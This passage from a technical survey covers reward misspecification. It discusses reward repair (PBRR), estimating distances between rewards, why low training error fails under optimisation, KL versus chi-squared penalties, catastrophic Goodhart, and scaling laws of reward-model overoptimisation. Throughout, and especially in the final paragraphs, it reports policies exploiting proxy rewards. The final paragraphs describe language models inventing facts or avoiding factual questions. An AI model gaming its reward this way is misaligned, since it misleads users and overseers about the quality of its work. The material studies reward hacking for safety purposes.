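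In tests with simulated preferences on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and a small grid, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, within the available number of comparisons. It always outperformed the reference policy, and it still did at least as well as the alternatives when that policy was random.

One of those alternatives, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), also adds a learned correction to an initial reward. It had worked well on simulated robot tasks and a real robot arm, where the initial reward was usually a helpful guide. On the hackable proxies it did much worse than PBRR, even with many comparisons. The method used the comparisons its reward model was least certain about, all from policies trained on the current reward, so it never compared those policies with a reference policy. Giving it PBRR's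 rule for learning corrections closed the gap only in traffic. The choice of comparisons therefore seems to matter as much as how the algorithm uses the answers.

PBRR also comes with a proof that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences based on regret, but the experiments used noisy simulated preferences based on return.

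A repaired reward is still a proxy, so one still has to decide when to stop optimising it. The researchers continued to optimise the repaired rewards for longer than PBRR had during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but eventually got worse in the glucose simulator.

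## Whether the distance can be known for a learned reward

Designers need the distance to the true reward to judge an inferred reward or to decide when to stop optimising a proxy, but they rarely know this distance. They can estimate it from samples if they have a way to look up true rewards, derive a bound from the method that produced the proxy, or assume a bound. None of these works well yet for rewards learned in large environments, so researchers there mostly measure other quantities, such as how well two rewards agree on the behaviour of the agent's initial policy.

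### Estimating the distance from samples

For environments too large for an exact calculation, Skalse and colleagues propose an approximation based on VAL, the canonicalisation that uses a value function. We train a neural network to predict this function for a fixed policy, such as the uniformly random one. We then use sampled transitions to estimate the canonicalised reward, and replace the sums in the lengths and the distance with averages over random transitions. We have to do this for both rewards, so we need a true reward we can query.

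The team tested the method in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. Each state has 11 numbers and each action has two. The estimates below are not halved, so they run from 0 to 2, and an angle θ corresponds to a distance of 2 sin(θ/2).

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Implied angle | Correct angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with random potential shaping | 0.897 | 53° | 0° |
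| Smaller extra reward for a second target | 1.257 | 78° | Unknown, probably small |
| Random reward | 1.378 | 87° | About 90° |
| Opposite of the true reward | 1.706 | 117° | 180° |

The ranking is right, but the estimated distance for a reward equivalent to the true one was 0.897 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this is because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise always increases the distance. That doesn't fit the last row, where the estimate is too low. A likelier explanation is that independent errors in the two canonicalised rewards pull the estimated angle between them towards 90°.

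An estimate this noisy can help a designer choose between two proxies, but it can't show that either is safe. At 53°, the inequality for the loss of true return allows a loss 80% as large as that from moving directly against the true reward, although this proxy could cause no loss at all. A designer could at least measure the noise by comparing the true reward with a shaped copy of itself, as in the first row.

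EPIC is much easier to estimate. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which introduced it, reports distances below 0.001 for equivalent rewards. EPIC's formula uses only averages of the reward function. If we use the same samples for both rewards, the shaping terms cancel exactly, however few samples we take. VAL requires a separate value function for each reward, and errors in the two don't cancel. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* adds that VAL takes considerably more computation because the value functions must be computed.

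Sampled EPIC distances have also been useful for learned rewards. In a maze task, rewards that were closer to the true reward under EPIC led to higher returns, even in a maze that the learning algorithm had not seen. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary rewards, but EPIC lacks STARC's guarantee on regret.

### Deriving a bound or assuming one

A bound derived from the learning method doesn't require true rewards, but it requires knowing how the data were produced. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the inferred reward is within ε of the true one if the demonstrator acts as the assumed model would when given a reward within ε of the true one. Showing that a real person acts this way is hardly easier than measuring the true reward.

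These bounds also depend on the choice of distance. The three standard behavioural models are unaffected by S′-redistribution, which can produce rewards at an EPIC distance of almost 1. Skalse and Abate point out that all three models therefore fail the definition of robustness under EPIC for every ε below 1, even when they are correct. EPIC is easy to estimate, but it supports almost no useful bounds of this kind, so obtaining them requires the other distance, which is hard to estimate.

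A designer who has to assume a bound can check how much the assumption matters. In the earlier three-action example, every bound between 3.7° and 90° stops the agent at the same point, so a rough guess is enough.

### Why a low training error is not enough

Designers usually do know how well a learned reward predicts judgements of held-out examples. Skalse and colleagues object that this shows only that the reward is accurate on one distribution of data, and that optimising the reward changes the distribution.

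Suppose a model can give a good, a mediocre or a bad answer.

| Answer | Probability at the start | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 49.99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.01% | 0 | 2 |

The learned reward's root-mean-square error is only 0.02, because the bad answer is rare. But the projected angle is 131°, and a model that fully optimises the learned reward always gives the bad answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which the overrated output has a probability of 2%.

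Training error weights each action by how often it appears in the data, whereas the projected angle weights all actions equally. Rescaling or shaping one of the rewards changes the error but not the angle.

A low enough training error guarantees a small angle if the starting policy has some chance of taking every action and the true reward isn't trivial. If the policy takes an action with probability p, a root-mean-square training error of ε allows an error of at most ε/√p on that action. With several states, p is the action's share of the occupancy measure. In the example, this limit is 0.02/√0.0001 = 2, which is the actual error. To guarantee an error below 0.1 on the bad answer, the training error would have to be below 0.001, and rarer answers would require an even lower training error.

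Low error can also be enough if the agent avoids rare actions. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, describe a result by Audrey Huang and colleagues about methods that sample answers from a base policy and use a learned reward to choose among them. They compare the chosen answers with those of some better policy π⋆. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π⋆(y)/π₀(y) over the answers y that π⋆ gives, where π₀ is the base policy. For any such method, there are rewards with error ε for which the regret is at least

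¼ · ε√C

A suitably cautious method can match this up to a constant factor. In the example, always giving the good answer has C = 2, so the achievable regret is of the order of 0.03. Fully optimising the learned reward gives a regret of 1.

The simplest of these methods is best-of-n, which samples n answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the example, the average true reward falls from 0.998 with best-of-10 to 0.37 with best-of-10,000, which usually finds the bad answer. Jain and colleagues saw best-of-n get worse beyond some value of n in tests on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Adding random noise to the scores prevented this, but the ideal amount of noise depends on ε and C, which are normally unknown.

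### Correlation under the starting policy

The correlation r that Laidlaw and colleagues use to define a proxy is easier to estimate than the projected angle, because estimating r requires true rewards only for behaviour sampled from the base policy.

r is also the cosine of an angle, but between different vectors. To get them, we subtract each reward's average under the base policy and multiply each entry by the square root of its share of the base policy's occupancy measure, without removing potential shaping. For the three answers, r is 0.997, so the angle is less than 5° instead of 131°.

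The correlation limits the loss of true return if we also know how far the agent has moved from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this by the χ² divergence, which adds up the squared differences between the two policies' occupancy measures, each divided by the base policy's value, with both measures scaled to sum to 1. With G for the gain in true return and P for the gain in proxy return, both in standard deviations under the base policy, their theorem is

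G ≥ (1/r) · (P − √((1 − r²) χ²))

The theorem holds for any policy that stays within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits. For the policy that always gives the bad answer, P is 5.0 and χ² is 9,999, so the theorem limits the loss to 3.0 standard deviations, which is the policy's actual loss.

The theorem justifies training on the proxy minus a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. In the example, λ is 0.02, and the best policy gives the good answer 99.4% of the time and the bad one 0.6%, which raises true return from 0.75 to 0.994. With the KL divergence penalty common in RLHF, true return is at most 0.94 at any penalty strength. The KL penalty is less effective because it grows with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer becomes, while χ² grows with the ratio itself.

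In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the difference was smaller. The base policy scored 16.37, and unrestrained optimisation of the proxy reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, with less variation between runs. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and the team did not train a policy on it for comparison because enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

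A designer has to know r to choose the penalty. Liu and colleagues show that the true reward's mean and standard deviation don't affect which policy has the best guarantee, so r is the only fact about the true reward that their method needs. But we can miss the errors that matter when we estimate r. If we judge 1,000 answers from the starting policy in the example, there is a 90% chance that none of them is the bad one. We would then estimate that r is 1 and set the penalty to zero.

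The projected angle has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't depend on where the agent starts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares two proxies for a system with five possible outputs. Proxy A overrates two poor outputs that are rare under the base policy, and proxy B overrates a worthless output that the base policy produces half the time. The angles and correlations in the table follow from Wahi's numbers.

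| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Projected angle | 69° | 73° |
| Correlation under the base policy | 0.93 | −0.43 |
| True reward at the start | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Highest true reward during optimisation | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| True reward in the limit | 0.10 | 0 |

The angles are almost the same, but optimising A initially more than doubles the true reward, while optimising B lowers it from the start. The correlation predicts this early difference, but not that A will eventually do almost as much damage as B.

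### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how a KL penalty performs when errors in the proxy reward are rare but extreme. In its model, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

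Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy return at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, the true return of such policies ends up no higher than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

To construct such a policy, we choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of an error above t to 1/t. The table compares a heavy tail, where an error above t has probability 1/t³ under the base policy, with a light tail, where it has probability e^(−t).

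| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 10,000 |

At either threshold, the average error rises by about 1.5 with the heavy tail and by about 1 with the light one. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence of this exploit shrinks towards zero as t grows, so a KL penalty can't prevent it, but the χ² divergence grows. The average error can rise by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so a χ² penalty prevents the exploit if the standard deviation is finite.

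Kwa and colleagues prove that true return grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The independence condition is essential. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has mean 0 and variance 4 for outputs whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true reward. But most of the very high scores come from large errors on mediocre outputs, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to 0.

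The projected angle contains no information about the tails of the error distribution. Its theory assumes finitely many states and actions, so every error has a maximum. The tails also depend on the base policy. If that policy produces an overrated output less often, an ordinary error can become a rare, extreme one while the angle stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models. The rewards for a chat model's answers were approximately normally distributed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. The team also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Outputting the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. They could not search all sequences, so more extreme errors may exist.

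### Over-optimisation in language models

Nobody appears to have published a STARC distance or a projected angle for a large language model's reward. The nearest case is *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which calculated EPIC distances for rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. The tasks had clear goals, and both the CLIP reward and the true reward depended only on the state the agent reached. For such rewards, EPIC's canonicalisation only subtracts a constant, so the distance can be computed from the ordinary correlation between the two rewards on sampled states.

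For a language model, even the exact angle might not be informative. If we treat each complete answer as one action, the angle gives equal weight to every possible string of text, and nearly all are gibberish. Two reward models could agree on every sensible answer and still have a large angle between them.

Researchers have instead measured how far optimisation moves a language model from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxies on its preferences and then optimised the proxies. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

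- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at d = α/(2β) and d = e^(α/β − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but, unlike the projected angle, does not measure how much two rewards disagree. Any effect of that disagreement is included in the coefficients α and β, which do not show it separately. When a KL-penalised policy has moved only slightly, its gain in true reward is roughly rσ√(2·KL), where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the starting policy and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The early part of the curve of true reward against KL therefore depends on this correlation. The point where true reward starts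 to fall also depends on outputs that are rare under the starting policy.

The turning point also differs between training methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model.

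More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible answer's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a proxy comes from M pairwise comparisons and the KL divergence is at most K, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

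σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7 and the limit is 4.2σ. Ten times as much data would raise it only to 4.7σ. They recommend increasing K in line with log(pM), since a larger K adds risk without raising the limit.

In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the highest true reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), as the theory predicts, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to locate each peak, and a designer would not have that model. Their rule sets a budget without requiring the distance between the rewards, but p is hard to measure and the rule doesn't specify the constant.

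Wahi gives a more general bound, published in September 2026. Suppose the proxy reward minus the true reward always lies within an interval of width W. Moving from the base policy to another policy then changes the average of this difference by at most

W √(KL/2)

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in the probability of any set of outputs to at most √(KL/2). The average difference cannot change by more than W, so the bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below 2. The standard formula for best-of-n guarantees a divergence below 2 only up to n = 19. The bound can also be very loose. In the example with three answers, true return under a KL penalty peaks at a divergence of 0.47, where the bound allows a change of 0.97 but the actual change is 0.04.

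Wahi's bound does not depend on the direction of the error, unlike the inequality based on the projected angle. In one of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely at first and the proxy overrates one of them. A policy at a KL divergence of only 0.013 produces that output more often, so it exploits the proxy more than a policy at 0.28 that produces it less often.

Researchers disagree about whether harm is inevitable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a widening gap between proxy and true reward as structurally guaranteed when the proxy simplifies the goal. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the process, but with diminishing returns. Wahi cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. This finding fits the geometric theory better than the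 survey's claim does, since in that theory many imperfect proxies never cause true reward to drop.

In *Better Call Reward* (October 2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while its proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still only 0.007. If that figure applied to whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy between these steps to about 8 percentage points. The figure is therefore probably an average per token, although chance may explain part of the drop on such a small test. Either way, a designer can't safely compare it with the KL values of Gao and colleagues.

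Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies on two reward models matched for accuracy. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, which levelled off instead of falling. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented facts about non-existent things in at least 97% of tests. The other gave higher scores to a show of diligence, and its policies avoided answering factual questions in 67% to 98% of tests. Because accuracy was the same for both reward models, a designer could not have used it to predict which of these failures to expect.
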